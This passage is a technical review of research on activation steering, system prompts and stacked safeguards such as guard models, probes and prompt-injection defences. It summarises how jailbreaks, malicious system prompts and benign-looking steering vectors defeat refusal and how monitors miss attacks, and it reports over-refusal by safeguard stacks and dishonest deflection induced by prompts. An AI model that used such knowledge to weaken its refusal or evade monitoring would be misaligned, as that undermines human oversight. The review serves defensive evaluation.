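The test steered three models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, and a language model scored the replies from 0 to 100. At the same coherence, an ordinary difference-in-means vector at one layer scored 29 to 35, while prompting scored 72 to 96. The new method, applied at every layer, slightly beat prompting on two Llama models and scored 84 against 72 on Qwen2.5-7B. Much of this gain came from steering every layer, since fixed vectors trained the same way for every layer scored 84 to 96.

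A single direction per layer could not reproduce the effect of every instruction, and training barely reduced the error for several formatting instructions. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method handles single instructions but not full system prompts. Developers therefore can't yet convert a full system prompt into a vector and expect the same behaviour.

### When the prompt and the vector agree

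Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest systematic test of steering and system prompts together in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Contrastive activation addition applies the difference-in-means method to pairs of multiple-choice answers. They steered Llama 2 13B Chat towards seven behaviours, with and without a system prompt that asked for the same behaviour. Each score is the average probability, over 50 questions, of the answer that matches the behaviour.

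| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

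For five of the seven behaviours, the system prompt and steering vector together worked better than either alone, and their effects were nearly additive. For coordination with other AIs, the prompt added 0.12, the vector 0.17, and the two together 0.32.

Refusal did not follow this pattern. The prompt alone raised it to 0.95, and it fell to 0.92 when the vector was added. The score had little room to rise, which doesn't explain the drop, but a 0.03 drop over 50 questions may be chance. The experiment had no jailbreaks, so it can't show whether the vector would have helped on requests where the prompt left more room for improvement.

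Later work on writing tasks found larger gains, but also a loss of quality at high steering strengths. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used prompts and steering vectors to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. With a matching prompt, steering Gemma 12B at a strength of about 0.5 changed sentiment as much as steering alone did at about 1.5. This advantage shrank as the strength rose. Above about 2, the summaries included invented facts that fit the vector and then became repetitive, whereas prompting alone hardly affected quality.

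The study concerns summaries, not safety, but it suggests that adding a refusal prompt might let a developer use a weaker refusal vector, which would damage answers less. It is unclear whether this would also reduce false refusals, because safety prompts cause them too.

One result from Braun and colleagues bears on safety training. At moderate strengths, neither a prompt nor a vector alone made Llama 3B write noticeably toxic summaries, but the two together did. The margin model is consistent with this. If a request has a margin of +1 and each control lowers it by 0.6, either one alone leaves it at +0.4, but both together bring it to −0.2. A developer who tested the two changes only separately would miss the problem.

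Heyman and Vandeputte also combined steering with prompting to make four models follow formatting instructions. Almost every combination beat the prompt alone. Adding token-dependent steering at one layer raised accuracy from 62% to 86% on Mistral-7B and from 86% to 93% on Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell by 6 points on Mistral and hardly at all on Gemma. The effects clearly add up here, but the models already tend to follow formatting instructions, and no attacker was trying to stop them.

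### Where each control is weaker

Using both prompts and steering vectors makes sense mainly if they fail on different requests. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared them on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Steering scored about the same as prompting on personality traits (91 vs. 88) and on misaligned behaviour such as deception (71 vs. 69), but far lower on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51 vs. 89) and stock characters such as pirates (67 vs. 89).

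Their explanation is that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the knowledge a role requires. Steering also roughly halved the relevance and coherence of replies, though these averages cover all trials and so may include steering strengths that no developer would choose. If refusal behaves like a trait, a vector should handle it well. A product's specific rules about what to refuse seem more like knowledge and probably belong in the prompt.

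*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) compares three defenses under attack on Qwen3.5-4B: a safety prompt, a standard refusal vector, and learned token-dependent steering. Lowet and Kurzeja trained the learned steering on about 18,000 synthetic documents that illustrate Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They then subtracted the effect of similar steering trained on documents about careful work, so that what remained reflected values more than writing style. The training data contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

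The harmful requests came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the replies. The last three columns show how many percentage points each defence cut from the attack success rate. The learned steering figures are averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Success with no defence | Safety prompt | Refusal vector | Learned steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed jailbreaks, average | 34.9% | 21.9 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
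| 75 random variants per request | 76.1% | 60.5 | 51.8 | 47.4 |
| PAIR (rewrites after each reply) | 44.3% | 18.1 | 40.6 | 30.5 |
| Crescendo (multi-turn) | 99.2% | 3.2 | 8.3 | 15.3 |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 95.0% | 4.9 | 6.9 | 44.0 |

The prompt worked best against random variants, and the refusal vector worked best against PAIR. Neither helped much against multi-turn attacks. Learned steering helped more, but its results varied widely across three runs, ranging from 6 to 46 points under PAIR, for example. It also raised false refusals on XSTest by an average of 21 points, compared with 10 for the refusal vector and 5 for the prompt.

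The safety prompt weakened further as Lowet and Kurzeja put more text between it and a jailbreak, using up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses. Eventually the model did worse than it did with no safety prompt. They suggest that the model attends less to a system prompt as the text after it grows. Steering remained effective because it acts on every token, wherever the prompt is.

Russinovich found a similar contrast for prompt injection. When an attacker kept revising its text, CounterSteer kept the attack's success rate to about a quarter of its undefended level on two models, while every prompt-based defence failed. These results suggest steering could make up for some of a prompt's weaknesses. But Lowet and Kurzeja tested each defence alone, so their comparison doesn't show that a model with both would be safer than one with the better of the two.

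### A protective vector against a malicious system prompt

The two controls can also conflict. When one company supplies a model and another writes its system prompt, the prompt itself may be the threat. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could counteract malicious prompts in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B.

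In the dishonesty test, the system prompt describes a mistake the model has made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user then asks about it. The honest and malicious prompts differ only in their closing instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. In the dismissiveness test, the malicious prompt tells the model to treat people in distress coldly.

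For each trait, Herbster and colleagues recorded the model's average activations over replies to good and malicious prompts, and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. This gives a direction u of length one and a boundary T. The position of a token is p = h·u, with malicious behaviour on the low side. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the positions for good replies, and G the gap between the means for good and malicious replies. They compared three ways to steer:

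- **Fixed addition:** h′ = h + αGu for every token.
- **Target projection:** if p < T, h′ = h + (μ + ασ − p)u.
- **Mirror projection:** if p < T, h′ = h + 2α(T − p)u.

The two projection methods do not steer a token that is at or above the boundary. They are therefore gated steering, but they check each token separately, whereas CAST checks once per request.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that good replies average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, malicious replies average −1, and the boundary is 2. The gap G is then 6. At a strength of 1, fixed addition moves a token from position 0 to 0 + 6 = 6. Target projection moves it to 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. Mirror projection adds 2 × (2 − 0) = 4 and moves it to 4, as far above the boundary as it was below.

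| Starting position (invented) | Fixed addition | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, clearly malicious | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 1.5, just below the boundary | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 4, already good | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Fixed addition pushes the good token far beyond the normal range. Mirror projection barely moves the borderline token, so it does less harm when the classifier is slightly wrong. The strengths used in practice were much larger, up to 5 for fixed addition, 4 for mirror projection and 36 for target projection.

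The table below shows the best settings. Another language model, GPT-oss-120B, scored each trait and the coherence of the text from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the trait score, then coherence.

| | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 94 / 95 | 83 / 95 |
| Malicious prompt | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 31 / 94 | 20 / 91 |
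| With fixed addition | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 | 80 / 93 | 71 / 95 |
| With target projection | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 66 / 92 | 77 / 95 |
| With mirror projection | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 | 54 / 93 | 78 / 95 |

Steering restored most of the lost compassion and, at best, a little over three-quarters of the lost honesty. Mirror projection restored only about a third of the lost honesty on Qwen. The vectors had an advantage because they came from the same kind of good and malicious prompts that the test used, so they should point almost directly against the shift that the malicious prompt causes.

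When the researchers steered only the tokens of Llama's reply, the model's honesty reached just 38 to 42. Most of the recovery therefore depended on also steering the prompt tokens, which probably weakens the malicious instruction as the model processes it.

#### What the correction cost

Fixed addition lowered Llama's MMLU score, normally 82.2, by about 13 points when steering for honesty and 7 when steering for compassion. Mirror projection lowered it by 3.3 points for honesty and almost none for compassion. Target projection lowered it by 4 points for compassion but 16 for honesty, because Llama's activations on ordinary text often fall below the honesty boundary and trigger unnecessary corrections. On Qwen, neither projection method lowered the score by more than about 2.5 points. Mirror projection preserved Llama's ability best but restored the least honesty.

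All three methods kept the restored trait through longer conversations, both in 5 turns of questioning about a concealed failure and in 10 turns with a distressed user. But under fixed addition, Llama repeated itself more and its compassionate replies became less coherent. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. Mirror projection caused the least repetition.

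A third test used prompts that told the model to insult people, a threat the projection methods were not designed for. Steering raised Llama's score for non-toxic replies from 20 to between 79 and 85, close to the 89 it had with a good prompt. But at the strength fixed addition needed, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time on everyday instructions, where 50% would mean no loss. (This 6% and the non-toxicity score come from nearby but different layers.) Both projection methods stayed close to 50%.

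#### Beyond malicious prompts

Herbster and colleagues then tested the honesty vector on MASK, where the contrast used to train it did not apply. This benchmark tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure to lie. Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target projection, 75.5% with mirror projection and 77.1% with fixed addition. Qwen's rose from 63.2% to between 76% and 79%. The MASK results are better evidence than the main test that the vector captures honesty and doesn't just reverse one instruction.

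The vector also made a model more honest after finetuning had misaligned it. Finetuning Llama on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned replies from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the vector from the original model raised the MASK score to 79.4% with target projection and 74.6% with mirror projection, both higher than before finetuning. The rate of misaligned replies fell only to 24.2% and 20.8% respectively, so more than half of the increase remained.

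In *Among Us*, a game in which impostors lie to the rest of the crew, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with target projection and to 80% with mirror projection. Herbster and colleagues attribute the change to honesty because, they say, these methods cause no measurable loss of ability. Their MMLU results contradict this for target projection, so some of the impostors steered this way may have played worse. The 80% figure for mirror projection is more trustworthy.

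These experiments show that a vector can counteract a malicious prompt without adding measurable delay when the developer knows which trait to protect. They don't test refusal under jailbreaks, which the paper leaves to future work. A model can be honest and compassionate and still answer a harmful request, so the results don't establish whether a refusal vector would keep working when a system prompt tells the model to ignore its safety rules.

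### A safe system prompt under a careless vector

The reverse conflict is probably more common in products, since a developer may write a careful safety prompt and then add a vector for another purpose. Panickssery and colleagues ran a small direct test. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered the refusal score from 0.78 to 0.56 with no system prompt, and from 0.95 to 0.82 with a prompt that encouraged refusal.

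The prompt seems to have reduced the harm from the vector, but this depends on the scale. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the vector lowered the score by 1.0 without the prompt and by 1.4 with it. This conversion is rough because the scores are averages. A simpler reading is that the prompt gave the model a better starting point and the vector then lowered the score as it usually does. The prompt more than offset the vector in this test, which used multiple-choice questions and no attacker.

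Activation steering can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests when prompting does not. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, gave Llama 2 13B Chat 100 requests reworded to sound less harmful. The model answered, or showed willingness to answer, 39% of them. Adding text that told it to comply had almost no effect. Subtracting a refusal vector raised the rate by about 3 percentage points, and subtracting a vector for the belief that the user is selfish raised it to 52%.

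The selfishness vector seems unrelated to refusal, and a developer might well subtract something like it to make an assistant more trusting. Unlike subtracting the vector, describing the user in words as kind or law-abiding mostly failed to raise the response rate, perhaps because the model has learned to discount users' favorable claims about themselves. About a tenth of the reworded requests were no longer harmful, but the vectors changed the model's responses mainly on those that were still harmful. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested text and vectors separately, so their results don't show whether a safety prompt would have offset the effect of subtracting the selfishness vector.

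Lowet and Kurzeja found a more severe effect in 2026 with a control they trained on careful-work documents. Used alone, this harmless-sounding control raised PAIR's success rate from 44% to about 100%. Reversing its sign also weakened the model's defences against jailbreaks, so the control was not simply the opposite of refusal. Again, they did not combine it with the safety prompt.

In the margin model, a steering vector could cancel the effect of a safety prompt, even if the vector was only meant to change formatting. Suppose a disguised request has a margin of −0.5, so the model answers it. A safety prompt adds 1, and the model refuses. The formatting vector then subtracts 1, and the model answers again. If the developer tested the prompt before adding the vector, the results were accurate then but no longer apply to the product.

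### An experiment that varies all three

A search found no published experiment that varies system prompts, steering and jailbreak attacks together. Panickssery and colleagues vary prompts and steering vectors together but don't test attacks. Xiong and colleagues attack models with and without benign steering but don't vary a safety prompt.

Research on prompts offers a partial template for measuring how steering and system prompts combine. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) defines an interaction effect as the safety rate with a system prompt and example conversations, minus the rate with the system prompt alone. Its hypothesis is that examples help prompts that give the model a safe identity and hurt prompts that set it a safe task. The same subtraction would measure what steering adds to a system prompt. To learn whether the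 two interfere with each other, a developer would also need to measure the effect of steering without the system prompt.

For steering, that takes four versions of the model: with neither control, with the prompt, with the vector, and with both. If A is the attack success rate, the interaction is

I = (A with both − A with prompt) − (A with vector − A with neither)

Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time with neither control, 30% with the prompt, 40% with the vector and 15% with both. The vector lowers the success rate by 20 points without the prompt and by 15 points with it, so I = −15 + 20 = 5 points, and the vector helps slightly less when the prompt is present. But the vector divides the odds of a successful attack by 2.25 without the prompt and by 2.43 with it, which looks like slight reinforcement. Researchers should report all four rates because the conclusion can depend on the scale.

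The experiment should include pairs that agree and pairs that conflict: a safety prompt with a refusal vector, a safety prompt with a benign vector such as one for JSON output, and a malicious prompt with a refusal vector. A neutral prompt of the same length and a random vector of the same magnitude would show how much of the effect comes from added text or disturbance alone. Each combination should go through the same tests as any steered model, including a count of false refusals, with attackers that adapt to that combination. Some tests should place long text between the system prompt and the attack, since the prompt's effect may weaken after the first message.

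Interactions take more data to measure than single effects because the errors of four rates add up. If all four rates are near 35% and each version receives different requests, HarmBench's 400 requests would give a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. A 5-point margin would take about 1,400 requests per version. Giving every version the same requests should lower the number needed, since some requests are harder to refuse than others whichever controls are on.

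## Whether stacked safety layers add up

Many products combine a system prompt and a steering vector with other safeguards. A filter may screen the user's message, a probe may monitor activations, and a guard model (a separate model that classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe) may check the answer. The usual argument for stacking safeguards is that an attack has to get past all of them. How much protection each one adds depends on how many attacks it stops that the others miss.

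### When a second safeguard helps

Suppose two safeguards check the same attacks, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that get past each. If the failure of one says nothing about the other, both fail on a share p₁p₂. Otherwise the result also depends on ρ, the correlation between their failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply a formula long known from research on combining classifiers:

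share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of two yes-or-no outcomes is the chance that both happen minus p₁p₂. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives ρ, and rearranging gives the formula.

A second safeguard helps less when its failures are correlated with those of the first. Two safeguards that each fail on 20% of attacks fail together on 4% if their failures are independent. If the correlation between their failures (ρ) is 0.5, it adds 0.5 × 0.16, or 8 percentage points, and they fail together on 12%. That is still better than either safeguard alone, but it is three times the rate a developer who assumed independence would expect. If ρ is 1, they fail on exactly the same attacks and the rate stays at 20%.

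Post-training, system prompts and steering could fail together because all three act on refusal inside the same model. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected similar joint failures among safeguards placed around a model, because an attack that changes the opening of the reply may disrupt several of them at once.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023 with weak safety training. They chose it deliberately, because they could not measure correlated failures in safeguards that never fail. The stack had seven members:

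- a likelihood filter, which blocks prompts containing text the model finds improbable
- a statistic that flags unusual tokens
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- a probe on a middle model layer
- a probe on an early model layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- an aggregator, which runs the model on four slightly garbled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority response

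The attack was an automated search that adapted to whichever safeguards were on, none of which was a steering layer. It used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and a language model scored the replies with the StrongREJECT rubric.

The search succeeded on 74% of requests with no safeguards. The guard model cut this to 3% and the aggregator to 65%, while the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests as originally worded but none of the prompts that the search produced, so testing only the original wording would have been misleading.

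#### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that earlier work tended to confuse:

- whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a new prompt for each
- whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the formula describes
- how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack, which is what a developer needs to know

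Testing safeguards separately can give very different results from testing them as a stack. A fluent prompt may get past a likelihood filter but not a guard model, even if another prompt for the same request would get past the guard. In a stack, one safeguard may also change the input to the next.

When the search attacked each safeguard separately, the failures of most pairs of safeguards were strongly correlated, at 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs without the guard model. But two runs of the search on the unprotected model also had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and adjusting for that difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation between these pairs of safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not show that any particular combination of mechanisms caused the rest.

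In the test on shared prompts, the likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed on the model's own replies. Two safeguards with the same blind spot could also produce a correlation this high, so a developer should include the unprotected model in any such comparison to tell the two cases apart.

#### What the assembled stack did

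Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted how a stack would perform by counting the requests on which every layer failed when attacked on its own. They then attacked the stack itself.

| Stack on Vicuna-7B | Predicted attack success | Measured | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Likelihood filter and token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
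| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and system prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The six-member stack outperformed its best member by 7 points, rather than the predicted 17. No pair outperformed its better member. In the seven-member stack, the guard model accounted for nearly all of the effect.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between safeguards, but the randomness of the search could explain much of it. Two runs on the unprotected model each succeed 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62, so by the formula both succeed on about 67% of requests. The same method would therefore predict a 67% success rate for a model with no safeguards, which is 7 points too low, and the gaps for the four pairs are about that size. The likelihood filter and the token statistic hardly ever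 blocked anything, so they had little chance to interact, yet their gap is as large as most of the others. Whatever the cause, the prediction is still too optimistic to rely on.

The evidence on false refusals is stronger, because measuring them doesn't require searching for attacks. Vicuna alone refused 8% of 100 harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the requests were refused under at least one of them. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no single safeguard had refused. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398. The system prompt and the aggregator both change how the model generates its reply, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Refusal steering often raises false refusals by itself, so adding it could plausibly make such a stack refuse even more harmless requests.

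On Llama-2-7B, which has much stronger safety training, attacks on the unprotected model succeeded 14.7% of the time. The stack without the guard model cut this to 6.3%, against a prediction of 1.3% and a rate of 5.3% for the system prompt alone. The full stack let no attacks through, but it also refused every harmless request. (The unprotected model already refused half of them.)

The guard model's strength also depended on the attacker. When another language model rewrote the requests, the attack success rate against Vicuna's guard rose from 3% to 19%, even though this attack used about a thirtieth as many attempts. The study covers two older 7-billion-parameter models and single-turn attacks, so its percentages are weak evidence about current commercial stacks. The more useful result is that testing the layers separately and together gave different results.

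### Why steering fits the formula poorly

A filter passes or blocks a prompt and leaves the model behind it unchanged. Steering changes the protected model itself rather than passing or blocking prompts, so it has no failure rate of its own to put into the formula. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test the following argument, which is an inference from how steering works.

Take a model and a guard that each miss 20% of attacks, with a ρ of 0.5, so that 12% get past both. A formatting vector then doubles the model's own failure rate to 40%. If nothing else changes, the joint rate becomes

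0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5√(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.18

A developer might underestimate the damage because the guard masks part of it. But the guard's failure rate and ρ may change too. For example, if the vector turns replies into JSON, a guard that checks replies has to classify harmful content in an unfamiliar format.

Steering affects probes more directly. Suppose a probe's score is u·h − c, where u is its direction and c its threshold. Adding αv at the same model layer changes the score by α(u·v) for every request. The gap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests stays the same, so the developer can correct for the shift by moving the threshold. If the probe is several model layers later, the shift may differ between requests, in which case no single threshold will correct it. Steering doesn't change how a probe before the steered model layer scores the user's prompt.

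Some evidence suggests that shifts inside a model can make a probe fail. In *SteeringFrames* (2026), a change to the input that made a vision-language model more compliant cut a refusal-direction probe's ability to separate harmful from harmless requests from 0.99 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. This is only an indirect test of steering, because the experiment changed the input and did not use a steering vector. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that simple probes could tell steered activations of Llama-3.1-8B from unsteered ones, and did so more accurately as steering strength rose. A probe trained on the unsteered model therefore has to work on activations unlike those it learned from, so the obvious precaution is to retrain it with steering on.

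A guard model can miss the same harmful requests as the model it protects. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard on mildly worded harmful requests that the protected model had answered, and the guard flagged only 26% of them. Steering the guard's activations along a direction for blunt wording raised this to 91% without changing the text. Random directions of the same length left it at 26% to 28%.

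Steering could in principle help a guard catch more of what a model misses. But a direction learned only from harmless prompts also raised the catch rate, to 70%, which suggests that the guard was responding to bluntness more than intent. Steering might therefore also make it flag many harmless requests.

### Two safeguards that cover different weaknesses

Stacked safety layers work best when they fail for different reasons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined two such safeguards for open-weight models. They filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They also applied circuit breaking to some of these models. This form of training makes a model's activations on harmful material perpendicular to what they were before, which disrupts its processing of that material.

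Filtering keeps the model from learning the information, while circuit breaking interferes with its use. O'Brien and colleagues measured both with multiple-choice and similar questions about biology that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The two safeguards had different weaknesses:

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on ordinary text | Held | Quickly failed |
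| Example questions and answers in the prompt | Held partly | Held better |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |

Models with both defenses resisted the example questions better than models with filtering alone, and were also harder to break with attacks that altered their activations directly, the test closest to steering. A steering vector can't make a model recall something it never learned, so benign steering may weaken filtering less than it weakens refusal training. However, O'Brien and colleagues did not test ordinary steering vectors.

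No combination of safeguards withstood an attack that paired further training on biological material with a passage containing the answer. This fits the pattern in the table, since training can undo circuit breaking and the passage supplies what filtering removed. An attacker who can use both methods can defeat each safeguard with a different one. A third measure, training on deliberately false biology texts, brought no clear benefit over filtering and often increased the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions.

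### The same guardrails around different models

Whether stacked safety layers help can also depend on the model inside the stack. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear power plant's control room run by five AI agents. An attacker sends the agents misleading messages over several turns and succeeds if the plant loses a critical safety function. Ten optional guardrails check things like the sender's identity and whether two operators have approved an action.

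With all ten layers on, the attack success rate fell from 27.1% to 20.2% when GPT-5.4-mini played the operators, but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Each rate comes from about 287 sessions. If the sessions were independent, the margin of error on each difference is 7 to 8 points, so the 2.1-point rise with Claude may well be due to chance, and the 6.9-point fall with GPT is of borderline statistical significance.

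Single configurations differed much more. With the guardrails on and the plant running normally, adding a safety adviser played by the same model as the operators cut the success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude. In the logs, Claude's adviser approved many requests from impostors that GPT's adviser vetoed. Lee and colleagues also suggest that some guardrails work only when operators submit actions in a structured form, whereas Claude more often wrote ordinary prose. They ran each model with one random seed and call for repeated runs before anyone relies on the largest differences.

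Lee and colleagues also replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models. Each model failed on 9% to 12% of the attacks, 34% of the attacks defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. The failures look closer to independent than to "nearly disjoint", as the paper describes them. If the models failed independently at the same rates, about 37% of attacks would defeat at least one model, and the expected number defeating all four would be close to zero.

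Independence still helps a stack of safety layers. A panel that acted only when all four models approved would have blocked every recorded attack. But Lee and colleagues did not run such a panel or let an attacker adapt to it, and it would also block legitimate actions whenever any one model rejected them.

### Safeguards that break each other

A stack of defences can also look secure because the agent no longer completes its tasks. *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences against indirect prompt injection, alone and in combinations of up to four. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and did office, banking and travel tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that checks both whether the agent completed the task and whether the attack succeeded. The tailored attacks in the last column were designed against each complete stack.

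| Stack | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success, standard attacks | Attack success, tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 80.0% | 13.3% | not applicable |
| Content markers and tool restriction | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Four defences | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% |

The four-defence stack stopped every standard attack, but it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, and tailored attacks succeeded against it as often as against the two-defence stack. The two stacks share no defences, so the comparison doesn't show what adding defences to the smaller one would do. It does show that a longer stack can be far less useful and no safer against tailored attacks.

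Chen and colleagues traced six of the 38 failed tasks to a single defence and 30 to interactions between defences. The cause of the other two was unclear. In one test, a defence that marks untrusted text added its marker to a file number, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. In another, the marker made a short title long enough to trigger a cleaning tool, which deleted the word "Help" from "Help me" because it looked like a command. Running the cleaning tool before adding the marker solved that problem.

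Preserving information about where cleaned text had come from raised the four-defence stack's task completion from 5% to 35%, while attack success on the standard tests stayed at zero. Some conflicts between defences are therefore engineering faults that a developer can fix. These defences all act on text or tools, so a developer can read in a log exactly what each one changed. Conflicts between steering vectors are harder to inspect because a log of activations is a list of numbers.

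### Several steering vectors at once

A company that steers for format may also want to steer for tone and for refusal. The simplest method adds all the vectors. With two vectors of length one,

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

the activation's position along v₁ changes by α₁ + α₂cos(v₁, v₂). It equals the intended α₁ only if the vectors are perpendicular.

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured these angles in Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors for concise and expert replies had a cosine of −0.45, so adding both at strength 1 weakens each one's effect along its own direction by almost half. Casual and empathetic replies had a cosine of 0.46, which strengthens each by almost half. The longest vector at a layer was also up to 2.8 times the length of the shortest, so it can dominate the sum. Instead of adding vectors, they rotate the activation within a space shared by all the target traits,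 which gave stronger and more balanced control on three models.

Studies often find that combined steering interventions interfere with each other. In *LinEAS* (2025), combining two steering maps produced both intended concepts in only 19% of texts, barely more than the 17% achieved by a prompt asking for both. Impure vectors may be one cause. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues argue that a vector computed as a difference in means tends to blend several concepts, so two vectors with different names may partly steer the same thing.

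#### Does making the vectors perpendicular help?

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to separate overlapping vectors, mainly in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their method treats the relevant part of an activation as a combination of the vectors and sets the amount of each independently. They measured interference by how much one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of the other. For strongly overlapping pairs, interference averaged 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with their method.

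Part of that gain came from setting positions instead of adding a fixed push. Setting them without separating the vectors gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set last, an average of 0.67, which is below 0.83. Separating the vectors removed the effect of order.

An example with invented numbers shows why interference can remain. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2.2, 1.6) contains 1 unit of v₁ and 2 of v₂. Raising the amount of v₁ to 3 gives (4.2, 1.6), which still contains 2 units of v₂, but the dot product with v₂ rises from 2.6 to 3.8. If later layers detect the second trait through that dot product, the trait gets stronger even though the amount of v₂ hasn't changed.

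The practical results were mixed too. Steering Llama away from sycophancy also lowered its warmth score from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding a warmth vector raised it only to 30%, and separating the two vectors brought it to 42% or 43%.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) had more success with plain addition in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. In four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they combined a vector for the output language with one for conciseness or one that suppresses refusal. Both effects persisted when they applied each vector at the model layer where it worked best, and combining three vectors partly worked. The vectors were already nearly perpendicular, and combinations became less reliable as the vectors overlapped more.

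For safety, this result is less reassuring than it sounds. If vectors don't interfere, one that weakens refusal keeps its full effect beside the others. Making two benign vectors perpendicular to each other also does nothing about their angle to the refusal direction w. Together they change the refusal margin by

α₁(w·v₁) + α₂(w·v₂)

With w = (0.6, 0.8), the perpendicular vectors (−1, 0) and (0, −1) lower the refusal margin by 0.6 and 0.8 at strength 1. Together they lower it by 1.4, so the model may refuse a request under either vector alone and answer it under both. The same can happen with a system prompt and a steering vector that both weaken refusal.

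Side effects may accumulate because different vectors tend to have similar ones. When Ong and colleagues analysed the effects of steering dozens of behaviours, one pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. It ran roughly from elaborate, helpful replies to terse ones. If two vectors both push towards elaboration, their side effects should partly add up even when their purposes are unrelated. This remains a prediction because Ong and colleagues measured one vector at a time. Safety behaviours also followed the pattern less consistently across model families.

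Tuning the strengths of several vectors together may work better than tuning each alone. In *Steer2Adapt*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for a weighted combination of concept vectors for each task, penalising any combination that turned a right answer into a wrong one. Scores improved by an average of 8.2% across nine reasoning and safety tasks and three models. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the refusal task rose from 80.5 to 88.5, whereas a single fixed vector lowered it to 61.3.

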